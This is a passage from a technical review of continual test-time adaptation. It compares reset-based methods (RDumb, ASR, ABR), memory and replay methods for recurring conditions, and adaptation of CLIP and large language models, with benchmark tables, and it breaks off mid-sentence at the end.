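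This was awkward for the field because continual adaptation is supposed to benefit from what a model learns over a whole stream, and RDumb regularly discards all of it. If a method that retains what it learns for longer can't beat RDumb, either the method learns nothing of lasting use or the damage it accumulates cancels the benefit. RDumb is therefore a harder baseline to beat than the frozen model.

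Later results weaken the challenge slightly. When Lim and colleagues reran the methods, EATA matched RDumb on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium and fell behind only on CCC-Hard. ROID, without any resets, beat RDumb on the three levels by 0.4, 1.1 and 2.7 points.

RDumb's main strength is that it rarely fails badly. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, it had the best average accuracy over five long streams with batches of 64, at 53.3%, although it came first on only one. But it can still do worse than the frozen model, scoring 51.5% against 54.7% on DomainNet-126 with batches of 10. Recomputing the batch statistics without any learning scored 49.6%, so the loss probably came from poor statistics, which restoring the weights can't fix.

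### What a fixed interval costs

Resets do little harm if the model relearns quickly. Press and colleagues found that ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and that its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. However, a car that classifies 30 objects a second would need about seven minutes to process that many.

The best interval depends on how fast the model improves and how fast it then deteriorates. Let a(s) be its accuracy s batches after a reset. If it resets every T batches, its long-run accuracy is

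A(T) = (1/T) · Σ a(s), summed from s = 1 to T

Lengthening the interval by one batch raises the average accuracy since the last reset, A(T), only if accuracy on the added batch, a(T+1), is above A(T). The best time to reset is therefore when accuracy has dropped to that average. An operator without labels can't tell when this happens, because measuring accuracy requires labels.

Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 20% to 40% over the first 200 batches after a reset and then falls by 1 point every 200 batches. The best reset interval is about 920 batches, which gives an average accuracy of 36%. If accuracy falls ten times as slowly, the best interval is about 2,800 batches, but resetting every 1,000 lowers the average by less than a point. If it falls ten times as fast, the best interval is about 350 batches, and resetting every 1,000 lowers the average from 33% to 22%. An interval that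 is too long can therefore reduce average accuracy much more than one that is too short.

Press and colleagues chose to reset every 1,000 batches using labelled images with four corruptions that don't appear in the main benchmark. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. The interval didn't need precise tuning on that stream, but a real stream may change at a different pace.

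Lim and colleagues compared accuracy on CCC-Hard over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the others raised it by 4.3. Resetting avoids collapse, but its immediate effect was an average loss of about 2 points. After a harmful reset, the model took 214 batches on average to match its best batch accuracy from just before the reset. This figure is noisy, because a single lucky batch can set the target or meet it, but it is close to the 200 batches that ETA needs to adapt from scratch.

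### Waiting for a warning sign

An operator could instead reset the model only when something looks wrong. In SAR, Niu and colleagues reset it when a running average of the entropy drops below a small threshold, which they take as a sign of collapse.

Niu and colleagues tested this rule on images sorted by class. With a vision transformer, it raised SAR's average accuracy from 54.5% to 58.2%. The whole gain came from two of the 15 corruptions, snow (from 19.7% to 49.1%) and frost (from 22.1% to 48.3%). With the group-normalized ResNet-50, the rule made no difference, even though SAR scored only 9.2% on elastic distortion, compared with 18.7% for the frozen model. A model can evidently do much worse than the frozen one without its entropy falling low enough to trigger a reset.

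Low entropy is also a late sign, because it appears only after the model has become confident in its wrong answers. Lim and colleagues added SAR's rule to ROID on one CCC-Hard stream, and accuracy fell from 11.8% to 5.3%. The drop could partly be chance, since ROID's results vary widely between streams, but the rule clearly didn't fix ROID's low accuracy.

Other methods detect changes in conditions rather than damage. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) compares each batch's batch-normalization statistics with their running average and treats a sudden difference as a sign of new conditions. A traffic jam also shifts those statistics, so it could trigger a false alarm. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the recent mean. If the entropy were normally distributed,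 chance alone would trigger a reset about once in 80 batches.

On nine CCC-Medium streams of a million images each, Mishra's rule with full resets averaged 44.2%, and RDumb averaged 41.6%. The gain was 5.7 points on the fastest-changing streams and only 0.5 on the slowest, which fits the idea that a fixed interval suits some speeds better than others. Mishra also concluded that full resets beat partial ones, in which every weight moves only part of the way back. But this comparison isn't settled, because the paper reports 44.3% for a partial reset in one experiment and about 41.7% in another.

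### ASR: resetting part of the network

Lim and colleagues' own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), checks whether predictions are becoming concentrated on a few classes. It works on top of another method, such as ROID. With ResNet-50, it does the following after each batch.

1. Average the logits over the batch and turn the result into probabilities p̂. The concentration is C = Σ p̂ · log p̂, the entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes it ranges from −6.91, when p̂ is even, to 0, when p̂ puts everything on one class.
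2. Compare C with its running average C̄. If C is no higher, update the average to μ · C̄ + (1 − μ) · C and carry on.
3. If C is higher, reset a share r = 0.5 + 20 · (C − C̄) of the adjustable layers, up to a maximum of 1, starting from the output end. At least half the layers always go back to their original weights, and all of them do if C exceeds the average by 0.025.
4. After a reset, restart the average at minus the logarithm of half the number of classes, which is −6.21 for 1,000 classes. This is high enough to prevent another reset straight away on an ordinary stream.

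Averaging the logits before converting them to probabilities gives confident predictions more influence. Suppose one object has log-odds of +6 of being a car and another has −1. Their average probability of "car" is 0.63, but their average log-odds of +2.5 correspond to a probability of 0.92. Lim and colleagues wanted this emphasis because most of the learning comes from confident predictions. When they averaged the probabilities instead, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%.

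They reset the layers nearest the output because earlier studies found that training with wrong labels damages those layers first. Kim and colleagues' adjustable buffer layers also failed worst when they were near the output.

The running average can only fall between resets, because any concentration above it causes a reset instead of an update. Once the average has fallen close to the stream's usual level, an ordinary fluctuation is enough to trigger a reset, even if the model is working well. ASR's rule therefore acts partly as a timer, which runs more slowly when the adapted and source models disagree on more inputs, because ASR then sets μ closer to 1.

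Resets also erase useful learning, so ASR adds a penalty to the loss:

λ · Σ F̄ᵢ · (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

This penalty has the same form as EATA's, but it pulls each weight towards θ̄ᵢ, an average of its earlier adapted values, instead of its original value. F̄ᵢ measures how important the weight was during that earlier adaptation. Between resets, ASR averages the weights and importances over all batches equally, so that the latest weights, which are the most damaged, don't dominate. At each reset it blends these averages into the long-term record with a coefficient of 0.1. The penalty's strength λ grows with the square of the share of inputs on which the adapted and source models disagree.

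### What ASR gained

The table shows Lim and colleagues' accuracies on CCC-Hard, in per cent.

| Method and network | No resets | Every 1,000 batches | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA, ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 9.77 | 17.10 |
| EATA, ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 11.09 | 16.22 |
| CMF, ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 15.04 | 21.04 |
| PeTTA, ResNet-50 | 6.00 | 5.81 | 7.27 |
| ROID, ResNet-50 | 12.48 | 15.41 | 22.21 |
| ETA, vision transformer | 1.22 | 23.27 | 24.45 |
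| ROID, vision transformer | 14.30 | 25.72 | 28.09 |

Periodic resets raised ROID's accuracy on ResNet-50 by 2.9 points, and ASR raised it by 9.7. On the vision transformer, ASR's lead over periodic resets is only 1 or 2 points, so most of the benefit there comes from resetting at all. On the easier levels, CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, periodic resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on ResNet-50, while ASR raised it by 1.5 and 2.3 points respectively. ASR also increased the time per batch from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds.

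Lim and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of ASR, using ROID and one stream for each level.

| Version | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID without resets | 49.74 | 40.19 | 11.81 |
| Full ASR | 51.19 | 42.42 | 21.36 |
| Reset every 20,000 batches | 49.83 | 40.58 | 17.16 |
| Reset all layers | 49.83 | 40.35 | 15.99 |
| Always reset the last half | 50.91 | 42.07 | 20.80 |
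| No recovery penalty | 51.04 | 42.19 | 20.18 |

Keeping the early layers matters most on CCC-Hard, where it adds 5.4 points. Working out how many layers to reset adds only 0.6 points over always resetting the last half, and the recovery penalty adds 1.2. Adaptive timing adds 4.2 points over the best fixed interval tested, which was 20 times RDumb's interval of 1,000 batches. At RDumb's interval, the version with fixed timing scored just 1.1% on CCC-Hard and 16.0% on CCC-Easy, far below the frozen model, so an interval that suits one method can evidently work very badly for another.

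ASR also needs tuning. Lim and colleagues chose its settings using 5% of one labelled CCC-Hard stream, or about 375,000 images, and the vision transformer needed very different ones. The reset trigger is also sensitive. On four corruptions that repeated in turn, ROID scored 38.0% without resets and 41.6% with ASR. Resetting only when the concentration exceeded its average by 0.01 lowered the score to 38.1%.

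In standard CCC runs, conditions change at a fixed pace, which could favor resetting at a fixed interval. Lim and colleagues therefore gave each corruption a random duration. On this irregular version of CCC-Hard, ROID scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with periodic resets and 21.6% with ASR. On the regular version with the same order of corruptions, the scores were 9.6%, 14.0% and 21.2%. The results show that ASR can handle irregular timing, but they are weak evidence for Lim and colleagues' suggestion that a fixed schedule is a hindrance when changes are hard to predict. ROID scored higher with periodic resets on the irregular version than on the regular one, and periodic resets lost their advantage over no resets only because ROID without resets improved by 7 points. With ETA, periodic resets still added 10 points on the irregular stream.

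### When the skew is real

The hardest case for ASR is a stream whose classes really are uneven. In a traffic jam, correct predictions are concentrated on cars, and ASR treats such concentration as a sign of collapse. Lim and colleagues accept that real skew can't be told apart from collapse without labels. They argue that steady skew also raises the running average, so only a further rise triggers a reset. They also argue that needless resets do little harm, because a one-sided batch would have biased the model anyway.

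Their evidence comes from temporally correlated Concatenated ImageNet-C streams, with the Dirichlet parameter at the usual 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Shuffled | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.61 | 43.63 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 batches | 46.39 | 46.13 |
| ETA with ASR | 47.17 | 46.83 |
| ROID | 48.58 | 48.25 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 batches | 48.00 | 47.67 |
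| ROID with ASR | 49.50 | 49.14 |

ASR still leads, but the skew was too mild to test most methods much. CoTTA lost only 0.2 points here, whereas its error was 97% on Gong and colleagues' fully sorted images. The skew did harm some methods. DA-TTA, a 2024 method that resets when the inputs move far from the training distribution, fell from 34.6% to 3.3% accuracy.

The first reply also conflicts with ASR's published procedure. The running average can only fall between resets and always restarts at the same value, so it can never rise to match a heavily skewed stream. In a driving model with ten classes, for example, the average restarts at −1.61. If the averaged prediction in a traffic jam gives "car" 0.91 and each other class 0.01, the concentration is −0.50, which triggers a full reset. The average then returns to −1.61, and the next batch triggers another reset. The model would adapt to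 nothing until the jam cleared. It would also lose most of its record of earlier learning, since each reset replaces a tenth of that record, leaving about 12% after 20 batches. The reply does hold for the vision-transformer settings, where the average restarts above the highest possible concentration and so can settle on a skewed level after one false alarm.

For the second reply, Lim and colleagues ran ROID on one of the correlated streams with a more sensitive trigger. This caused more needless resets, but accuracy rose. That makes sense when runs of a class are short, because a reset undoes harmful updates and the other classes soon return. In a stream that stays skewed, constant resets would protect the model from collapse but give up most of what it could gain by adapting to fog.

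### Balanced re-initialization

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, use a different signal. Their method, ABR, runs the current model and an earlier version of it on the same images and looks for label flips, meaning images that the two versions assign to different classes. Each flip counts for more if the current model is confident and has become more so. Let LF be the smoothed total. ABR resets when LF has risen far enough above its lowest value so far:

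LF_t − LF_min > β · √(t − t_min)

where t_min is the time of the lowest value and β is 0.000002. A single flip to a confidence of 0.5 from 0.4 contributes 0.05 before smoothing, so a threshold this small must apply to a rescaled total.

In preliminary tests with a pseudo-label method, resets at four arbitrary times didn't improve long-term accuracy, while a reset just after a sharp rise in label flips did. This is consistent with RDumb, which relies on resetting regularly rather than at well-chosen times.

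ABR then blends the original and adapted weights:

θ ← λ · θ₀ + (1 − λ) · θ, with λ = LF_t / (LF_t + LF_min)

Because LF_t is above LF_min at a reset, λ is always more than one half. If label flips are at three times their lowest level, the weights move three quarters of the way back. ASR leaves the early layers unchanged and resets the later ones, whereas ABR moves every adjustable weight by the same proportion.

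ABR built on EATA scored 47.5% on Concatenated ImageNet-C, 51.4% on CCC-Easy, 43.7% on CCC-Medium and 12.7% on CCC-Hard. It led RDumb by 4.8 points on CCC-Medium, its largest lead, and by 3.1 points on CCC-Hard. In Lim and colleagues' tests, EATA with ASR scored 50.4%, 40.8% and 16.2% on the same three CCC levels, so ABR looks better on the easier streams and ASR on the hardest. But nobody has compared them in the same code, and the CCC-Hard score of EATA alone differed by 8 points between two implementations.

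Label flips may be a better reset signal than concentration when the skew is real. A traffic jam makes correct predictions concentrated, but it doesn't by itself make two versions of a model label the same image differently. If the jam moved the boundary between classes, their labels would start to differ, and a reset would be justified. Wang, Tong and colleagues tested ABR only on streams without deliberate skew.

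## Can a model keep what it learned for conditions that return?

A reset returns the car's model to weights that work well by day, so the model has to learn night conditions again each evening. Protecting clean accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily preserve what the model has learned about other conditions. Suppose one adjustable weight works best at 0 in clear daylight, +1 in fog and −1 at night. Pulling it back to 0 erases the adjustments for fog and night. If the weight can move freely instead, learning night overwrites the adjustment for fog.

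*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of a stability radius, the distance from a condition's best weights beyond which adaptation fails. In its analysis, noisy updates make the weights' variance grow in proportion to the number of steps. Averaging with the original weights at ROID's rate of 1% keeps the variance below the level that about 49 steps without averaging would produce. But that doesn't help if the best weights for fog and night are further apart than the stability radius.

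### Visiting the same conditions twenty times

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) tested several methods on the same series of corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class arriving close together. Because the corruptions repeat, harder corruptions can't explain a rise in error from one visit to the next. The table shows the error on ImageNet-C in per cent. The frozen model's error was 82.0%.

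| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 60.4 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| ROID | 62.7 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| RDumb | 72.2 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

EATA had the lowest error on the first visit, but by the last visit almost all of its predictions were wrong. On CIFAR10-C, TRIBE's error rose only from 15.3% to 18.0% over 20 visits, but its collapse became clear when Hoang and colleagues extended the test to 40 visits. RoTTA also collapsed on CIFAR10-C, eventually classifying almost every animal as a deer and most vehicles as airplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model were the most likely to merge.

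RDumb neither lost nor gained much. Its high error may be partly due to how often it was reset. Hoang and colleagues describe resetting it every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it every 1,000 batches.

In 2026, Lim and colleagues ran a similar test with four severe corruptions: three kinds of noise, then low contrast. Each visit had 5,000 images per corruption. They ran another test with clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches from ImageNet-D109. These are the accuracies in per cent.

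| Method | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-D109, visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 32.52 | 32.52 |
| CoTTA | 18.78 | 24.90 | 36.55 | 37.22 | 41.76 | 40.55 |
| PeTTA | 11.91 | 12.63 | 12.72 | 12.40 | 39.56 | 42.69 |
| ROID | 35.32 | 37.74 | 38.08 | 38.02 | 46.02 | 46.17 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 batches | 35.60 | 38.28 | 35.12 | 35.75 | 46.07 | 45.62 |
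| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 31.54 | 36.58 | 37.33 | 37.09 | 44.71 | 45.76 |
| ROID with ASR | 35.66 | 39.42 | 42.20 | 42.96 | 46.13 | 46.32 |

ROID gained 2.7 points between the first and last visits, nearly all of it by the second. This gain may not come from retaining what it learned earlier. About 234 batches passed before Gaussian noise returned, and by then ROID's averaging had removed some 90% of what it first learned there. ROID had also just adapted to other kinds of noise, whereas it started the first visit from the source weights, and this could explain the gain. A fairer test of memory would compare ROID with a second model that had adapted for equally long to different conditions.

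ASR, which resets mainly the later layers, gained 7.3 points. Without its penalty for moving away from earlier adapted weights, it still reached 41.19% on the last visit, so the penalty accounts for less than 2 points. With regular resets, scores dip whenever a reset falls within a visit. This happens on roughly every third visit, including the last.

On ImageNet-D109, neither ROID nor ASR gained more than 0.2 points over 20 visits to the same conditions, perhaps because the model learned nearly everything useful on the first visit.

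### PeTTA: a pull that grows with drift

PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues' own method, keeps one model and doesn't try to recognize returning conditions. It starts from RoTTA's image memory and running statistics, and measures how far the model's features have drifted. For each class it computes

γ = 1 − exp(−Σ (μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²)

where μ̂ᵢ is a running average of feature i over inputs that the model assigns to the class, and μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of that feature in the source data. The average of γ over the classes predicted in the batch, γ̄, then sets two controls:

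λ = γ̄ · λ₀  and  α = (1 − γ̄) · α₀

The first is the strength of the pull towards the original weights, and the second is the fraction of the distance to the student that the teacher moves at each step. With λ₀ = 10 and α₀ = 0.001, a sum of 0.5 inside the exponential gives a pull of 3.9 and a step of 0.0006. A sum of 3 gives a pull of 9.5 and a step of 0.00005, so the teacher almost stops moving.

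PeTTA also has an anchor loss, which keeps the student's predictions close to the source model's. This loss seems to account for most of the improvement. Over 20 visits to ImageNet-C, the average error was 93.4% with neither the pull nor the anchor loss, 68.1% with the anchor loss alone, and 60.5% with the full method.

PeTTA doesn't identify conditions, so it can't pick the wrong one, but its drift measure can be misleading. Fog changes a model's features even if the weights haven't changed, so γ may be high, and learning slow, just when the model needs to adapt. That may contribute to PeTTA's 12% in Lim and colleagues' test. But RoTTA scored almost the same on the first visit, so the parts the two methods share probably matter more. Recomputing the batch statistics alone would give about 16% on those four corruptions, judging by the error rates in *Learn Faster and Remember More* (Yang,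 Wen and colleagues, 2025).

The two groups also report conflicting results on CCC. Hoang and colleagues measured 64% error for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb on a stream where the frozen model's error was 83%. Lim and colleagues measured 77% for PeTTA and 61% for RDumb on CCC-Medium, where the frozen model's error is also 83%. A shorter reset interval could explain RDumb's poor result in the first test, but not PeTTA's poor result in the second.

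### ReservoirTTA: separate weights for each condition

ReservoirTTA avoids the conflict between fog and night by keeping a separate set of adjustable weights for each. It works on top of another method, such as ROID.

1. Pass the batch through the early layers of VGG-19, an older image network that stays frozen, and record the logarithm of each feature's variance. These numbers describe the batch's style, such as its texture and contrast.
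2. Compare the style with a stored center for each known condition. If it is too far from all of them, add a new center and a new set of weights, copied from the existing set whose predictions on the batch are the most confident and varied.
3. Update only the set that belongs to the closest center.
4. Blend the sets, giving more weight to those with closer centers, and predict with the result.

The threshold for "too far" comes from distances between batches of source images. An earlier method, from *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022), also matched images to separate modules by style, but it formed its style groups before deployment by clustering the source data.

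ReservoirTTA can misidentify a condition in two ways. If it mistakes night for fog, night's updates overwrite the fog weights, as they would in a single model. If it splits fog into two conditions, each set of weights learns from only part of the foggy data. A traffic jam could cause such a split, because an unusual mix of objects also changes the variance of features across a batch. Confusing similar conditions can be harmless. Vray and colleagues found that zoom blur and defocus blur have nearly identical styles, so one set of weights may well suit both.

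Vray and colleagues report that ReservoirTTA beats PeTTA, RDumb and CoTTA on recurring streams. In Lim and colleagues' test, however, adding ReservoirTTA to ROID lowered accuracy on all 20 visits. Three of the four corruptions were noise, so a single model could transfer what it learned from one to the next, while separate models would each have had less data to adapt to.

ReservoirTTA did better on CCC-Easy, which also cycles through those four corruptions but in milder, blended forms. It raised EATA from 49.5% to 51.5% and ROID from 49.9% to 50.9%. On CCC-Medium, Lim and colleagues report 42.0% for ReservoirTTA with both ETA and EATA. The results of the two sets of nine runs match to the last digit, so one was probably copied by mistake. Separate weights don't prevent collapse, since ETA with ReservoirTTA scored 1.15% on CCC-Hard, slightly below the frozen model.

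Another option is to store images from each condition instead of weights. *One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts recent inputs into clusters by the means and standard deviations of their features, and draws evenly from the clusters for training. When it reaches its limit on clusters, it merges similar ones. This removes the need to select between sets of weights, but a single set must work for every condition.

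### Stored prompts and old checkpoints

*DPCore* (2024) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns prompts, which are small sets of extra numbers fed to a transformer alongside the image. It stores each prompt with the feature statistics of the batches it was learned on. For a new batch, it blends the stored prompts, favoring those with similar statistics, and checks whether the blend brings the batch's features closer to the source statistics. Suppose the distance is 10 without a prompt and 6 with the blend, a ratio of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, DPCore accepts the blend, refines it with one training step and updates the stored entries. If the ratio is above the threshold, it learns a new prompt from scratch and stores it.

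This tests whether old knowledge is useful now, which is more relevant than whether two conditions look alike. But the test relies on feature statistics, which also change with the class mix. In a traffic jam, DPCore could learn a prompt that makes a batch of cars resemble the average of all classes. If DPCore wrongly accepts a blend, the update alters the entries for other conditions. Lim and colleagues' comparison did not include DPCore.

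BEE, a method by Yang and colleagues, stores whole checkpoints and aims to balance learning the current condition quickly against reusing what the model learned before. To learn quickly, it trains the student to match the teacher's intermediate features instead of its final predictions. To reuse earlier learning, it saves the student's weights every 30 batches and keeps up to 50 checkpoints. When the training loss jumps suddenly, BEE treats this as a sign of a new condition and finds the five checkpoints whose predictions differ most from the student's on the current batch. It then averages their weights with the student's, favoring the models whose predictions differ most from the rest.

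The reasoning is that a model whose predictions differ from the student's holds knowledge that the student has lost. But a collapsed checkpoint's predictions would also differ strongly from a healthy student's, and BEE has no labels to tell a collapsed checkpoint from a useful one. The measured benefit is also small. In one pass through ImageNet-C, reusing checkpoints lowered the error from 58.3% to 57.9%. Blending in only the source model gave 58.2%, and reusing checkpoints every 320 batches gave 58.0%. No corruption returned during that pass, so it tested transfer between similar conditions more than memory.

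### SloMo-Fast: two teachers

SloMo-Fast, a method by Iftee and colleagues, is designed to learn features that work in every condition, so it doesn't need to recognize any of them. A student model learns from two teachers. The fast teacher is a running average of the student and follows the current condition. Each class has a queue that stores the fast teacher's features for the most confident examples. The prototype for a class is the average of its queue, weighted towards the more confident examples.

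The slow teacher learns by gradient descent, updating only its normalization layers. Its losses pull features towards their class prototype, push different classes apart, and encourage predictions that are confident but varied. The final prediction is the sum of the student's and the slow teacher's outputs.

Before storing a feature, SloMo-Fast alters the image, for example by shuffling patches, and checks how much the prediction changes. Iftee and colleagues write that this check keeps features whose predictions are stable, but their formula keeps features whose predicted probability falls. For shuffled patches, the formula makes more sense than the description, since a prediction that depends on an object's shape should weaken when the shape disappears.

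The queues don't record which condition a feature came from, so a long spell of fog could fill them with foggy examples. Examples that the model confidently misclassifies could also enter a queue and distort its prototype. Iftee and colleagues report an average error of 34.7% over 11 kinds of stream, at least 1.5% better than earlier methods, but only some of those streams include returning conditions. They also argue that ASR's resets are harmful when conditions recur. Lim and colleagues' results don't support this, because ASR had the highest accuracy on the last visit in both of their recurring tests.

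### Replaying source examples

An operator who can keep some labelled training images can mix them into each update. AR-TTA, which Damian Sójka and colleagues introduced in 2023, blends incoming images with stored ones and trains on a matching blend of pseudo-labels and true labels. It also adjusts its normalization statistics according to how far the inputs have shifted. They tested it on CLAD-C, a set of real driving images taken by day and night, and on SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset. AR-TTA outperformed existing methods on these streams, where those methods often did worse than the frozen model.

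Lim and colleagues' results for RMT, a 2023 teacher-and-student method, show more clearly what replay itself adds. On the four recurring corruptions, RMT scored 27.63% on the first visit with or without source data. By the 20th visit, it scored 42.09% with the data and 39.76% without. On Concatenated ImageNet-C, it scored 45.0% with the data and 36.9% without, a gap of about 8 points. Replay therefore helped more on the stream with many different conditions, where a model has more opportunity to forget.

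Replay preserves what the model learned from the source data, which may not include night or fog. It also requires the operator to keep training images on the device. Iftee and colleagues point out that privacy rules, limited storage or the cost of transmission can prevent this, particularly in healthcare, finance and surveillance.

### Costs and when they pay off

Storing weights takes little memory if the method adjusts few of them. ROID adjusts about 53,100 weights in a ResNet-50, or 0.2 megabytes at the usual precision, so 16 sets take about 3.4 megabytes, compared with roughly 100 for the network. Vray and colleagues set a maximum number of models in ReservoirTTA, contrary to Iftee and colleagues' objection that it grows without limit as conditions accumulate. The methods differ more in how much computation they use and what they need from the training data.

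| Method | Main extra computation | Needed from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| PeTTA | Source model's predictions on each training batch | Feature means and variances for each class |
| ReservoirTTA | Early VGG-19 layers on each batch | Style statistics |
| DPCore | Passes with and without a prompt; full training for each new prompt | Feature statistics |
| SloMo-Fast | Two teachers and a student, two of them trained by gradient descent | None |
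| BEE | Two extra training rounds per batch; up to 50 model passes at each detected change | 50,000 images for a warm-up |
| AR-TTA | Blended source images in each update | Labelled images |

Memory can save at most the accuracy that a model would lose while relearning. Suppose accuracy in a returning condition climbs steadily from 20% to 40% over 200 batches, and a model with perfect memory would start at 40%. If the condition lasts 79 batches each time, as each corruption did in Lim and colleagues' test, memory raises average accuracy by 16 points. If it lasts 2,000 batches, the gain is 1 point. A car that classifies 30 objects a second would process about 20,000 batches in a 12-hour night, so remembering the previous night would raise average accuracy by only 0.1 points, although the first few minutes after dusk would be much safer.

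A 30-second tunnel supplies only 14 batches, so memory could add 19 points there. But the car would first need to pass through about 14 similar tunnels to collect 200 batches. Extra components can also lower accuracy at first. In Lim and colleagues' recurring test, ETA with ASR did worse than ETA alone on each of the first seven visits, and its running average didn't overtake ETA's until the 14th visit.

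The visits don't have to be regular. When Lim and colleagues varied their length and order, ROID with ASR still rose from 35.1% to 41.3%, while ROID alone rose from 34.1% to 36.8%.

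## Do large pretrained models forget when they are adapted in use?

Researchers can check an image classifier for forgetting by running it on clean images again, but a large pretrained model has no single set of clean inputs. A language model can do arithmetic, write code and answer questions about history, and adapting it to medical text could damage any of these abilities. Researchers therefore test it on a few benchmarks unrelated to the new data and miss any loss those benchmarks don't cover.

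Most large pretrained models are transformers without batch normalization, so they have no batch statistics to distort or recompute. Developers often update them with correct answers or rewards, which avoids wrong pseudo-labels. But new learning can still overwrite old learning, as it did in McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiments. Findings about updates with labels may therefore not hold for updates without them, and vice versa.

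Many of the updates below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two small trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. As with a buffer layer, an operator can remove BA to restore the original model.

### Image-text models, without labels

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, maps images and text into the same feature space. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cyclist", and picks the class whose description is closest. A user can list hundreds of classes, and most of them may be absent from a given batch.

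*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on 11 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The first two columns show results for batches of 64 images, and the last shows results for each whole dataset processed at once.

| Method | 1–4 classes present | 5–25 classes present | All classes present |
|---|---|---|---|
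| Frozen CLIP | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| ZLaP | 27.5 | 44.7 | 66.4 |
| TransCLIP | 38.9 | 42.7 | 70.3 |
| EM-Dirichlet | 68.5 | 67.5 | 29.5 |
| StatA | 70.4 | 67.4 | 69.9 |

Methods such as ZLaP, TransCLIP and EM-Dirichlet can do far worse than frozen CLIP because they assume the wrong mix of classes. ZLaP and TransCLIP work best when the classes are evenly represented, while EM-Dirichlet penalizes the use of many classes. These failures aren't forgetting, since the methods leave CLIP's weights unchanged and process each batch independently.

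StatA, Zanella and colleagues' own method, estimates a center for each class as

μ_k = β_k · v_k + (1 − β_k) · t_k, with β_k = n_k / (n_k + 1)

where n_k is the number of images currently assigned to class k, v_k is their average and t_k is the class's text features. With nine images, the text gets a tenth of the weight. A class with no images keeps its text features, so a run of cars can't move the center for pedestrians. StatA also draws similar images towards the same class, as LAME does.

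Tent, which does update CLIP's weights, averaged 64.5% when the classes arrived one after another, slightly below the frozen model. Most of the loss came from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 48.3% to 37.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. EuroSAT has only ten classes, so each probably filled several batches in a row, which gave Tent longer to move the boundary. Zanella and colleagues suggest that Tent helps CLIP so little because CLIP has no batch normalization. That difference may also explain why sorting the images did much less harm to CLIP than to networks with batch normalization.

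Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods in the same code. On correlated streams, most of the methods they tested performed about the same as frozen CLIP and did worse as the correlation increased. They think CLIP's broad pretraining prevented severe collapse. But many of the methods don't update any weights, which would also limit the damage.

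CLIP can still collapse when updates accumulate. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) freezes both of CLIP's encoders and adjusts a few numbers that the text encoder receives alongside each class name. It normally discards these changes after every image. When Huang and colleagues let the changes accumulate, accuracy was good over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within four blocks of that size and ended at about 3%, even though CLIP's original weights never changed. A prompt can evidently fail in the same way as weights if it is learned from the model's own predictions.

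All these scores are for images in the stream, so they show harm during use but not how much of its ability on other images CLIP retained.

### Language models that learn from unlabelled text

*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) tried Tent and EATA on language models and proposed an alternative, TLM, which learns from the user's question instead of the model's answer. TLM minimizes the question's perplexity,

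P(x) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

where x₁ … x_T are the question's tokens, which are words or parts of words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, which was updated after every 100 questions while in use. The scores, out of 100, measure how much its answers overlap with reference answers.

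| Method | Geography | Agriculture | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 24.5 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 23.3 |
| Tent | 8.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| EATA | 10.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| TLM | 27.9 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 24.6 |

Entropy minimization ruined the model's answers in all four subjects, but it wasn't always so harmful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Tent lowered the same model's accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.8%, although EATA lowered it to 2.5%.

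TLM probably does better because a person wrote the question. Its words give the model something outside itself to predict, and they don't get worse when the model does. The robots' fixed critic had the same advantage. But predicting questions better doesn't guarantee better answers. For a small step η, the effect on the answer y is

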